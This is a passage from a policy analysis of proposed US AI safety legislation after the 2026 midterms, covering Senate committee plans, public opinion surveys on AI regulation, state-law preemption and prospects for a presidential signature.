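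Luján, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen all said a new committee would complement the existing ones. That partly answers Cruz, but that role would make the committee less useful for passing a law quickly. In 2019 the House set up a select committee on climate change but didn't give it the power to send bills to the floor. The committee published more than 500 pages of recommendations the next year, and other committees had to turn them into legislation. An AI committee with the same limits could question companies and coordinate rival plans, but the Commerce Committee would still have to approve Warner's bill.

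The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues the opposite, that a joint committee offers the best hope of action on the danger of automated AI research. The existing committees have less of a head start on that newer subject than on testing and incident reporting, where they already have several bills to work from.

Van Hollen lost the leadership election, 38 to 12. Lau and colleagues reported that Schumer has not said whether he supports a new committee. His spokeswoman, Allison Biasotti, said he was working with the incoming chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda", which suggests that he plans to rely on the existing committees. She promised "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers, whereas Warner had cut his bill down to the essentials in September. A comprehensive bill could attract more supporters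 but would also give opponents more to object to.

As majority leader in 2023, Schumer held nine private forums on AI with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the secrecy in part for the failure of the AI bills that followed. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away. Public hearings might not have kept Republicans involved, but they would have left a record for the new Congress to use. Hickok and Rotenberg want open hearings and a timetable this time.

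### What do voters want?

Large majorities of Americans favour regulating AI, and three surveys included questions about rules close to those in Warner's bill. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June (margin of error 2.8 percentage points). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,202 adults interviewed from 24 to 27 September (margin 3.5 points). For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies in June (margin 4.2 points).

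| Survey | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Verasight | Federal power to block an AI system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
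| AI Policy Institute | Government-led safety standards, or company-led ones | 62% government, 24% companies |

Two of these surveys found support before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins, so the break-ins did not create it. The power to block a model, which 80 percent favoured, goes further than anything Roll Call described in Warner's bill.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, got the lowest numbers, probably because it made people choose between two policies. Its results are a better guide to how a real political fight might go. In another of its questions, 78 percent preferred mandatory standards and 8 percent preferred no regulation.

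The public is less sure who should be in charge. In April, Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) asked 2,840 voters who should be responsible for AI safety, and 43 percent chose companies, 28 percent the government, and 26 percent an independent third party. This may be compatible with the preference for government-led standards, since people can hold a carmaker responsible for its brakes and still want the government to set the standard for them. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted experts outside both government and industry to regulate AI. Warner's board might therefore be easier to defend if most of its members were independent.

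Opinion on state laws is also less divided than the fight in Congress suggests. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead, 15 percent chose the states, and a third were not sure. But only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress passes federal rules.

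Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the question. In a Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent backed Sanders and Greg Casar's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults the same month, 48 percent favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted development to continue, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported. When the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory standards as an alternative to a ban on more powerful systems, respondents preferred the standards by three to one.

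A Republican senator considering defying Trump will want to know whether voters would change their vote over AI. The closest evidence is the NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in the poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Hickok and Rotenberg describe the same result as about "AI and data centers". On either description, the 56 percent includes people who were mainly angry about electricity bills or a building site near their home.

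It is therefore weak evidence of a mandate for testing frontier models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most important issue. In AP's survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

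The Senate has already responded on data centres, which voters can see near their homes. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and no AI safety bill has come near that level of support.

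### What could Trump sign?

Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the new Congress. He had earlier described that risk as biological or nuclear, so Democrats would have to persuade him to include AI agents that hack. In the House, more than two dozen members have joined a new AI safety caucus led by two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The caucus plans to help write bills and to look into AI incidents as they happen.

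The hardest problem is still how far a federal law should preempt state laws. Lori Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require audits of recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues reported. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. House Democrats have the votes to pass the bill alone, but without Obernolte it is unlikely to win 30 other House Republicans, so Trahan would have no realistic chance of overriding a veto.

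Trump has threatened to be "Mr. Veto", according to Common Dreams' *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen, But Says Message Received on 'Economic Populist Agenda'*. He was friendlier on 1 December, when he said he could still veto bills but that Democrats were interested in deals and "we want to make deals too", according to WPXI's *The Latest*. He mentioned health care but did not mention AI.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could align their bills with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and respect intellectual property, among other things. Trump might well sign a bill like that, but it would not let the government examine any frontier models. The framework came with a renewed call to override state AI laws, Maui Now reported, and Schatz has opposed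 such an override all year.

The White House accord may be a better starting point. Trump and six companies have endorsed its safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight. Congress could make these compulsory and also require companies to report serious incidents. Schatz would not get his safety board or his 45 days, but companies would have to keep their promises. Cruz would probably still want limits on state laws in return.

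Democrats could also attach such rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Members of both parties are trying to do this now with limits on chip exports to China, and both Mike Johnson and Jeffries support the idea.
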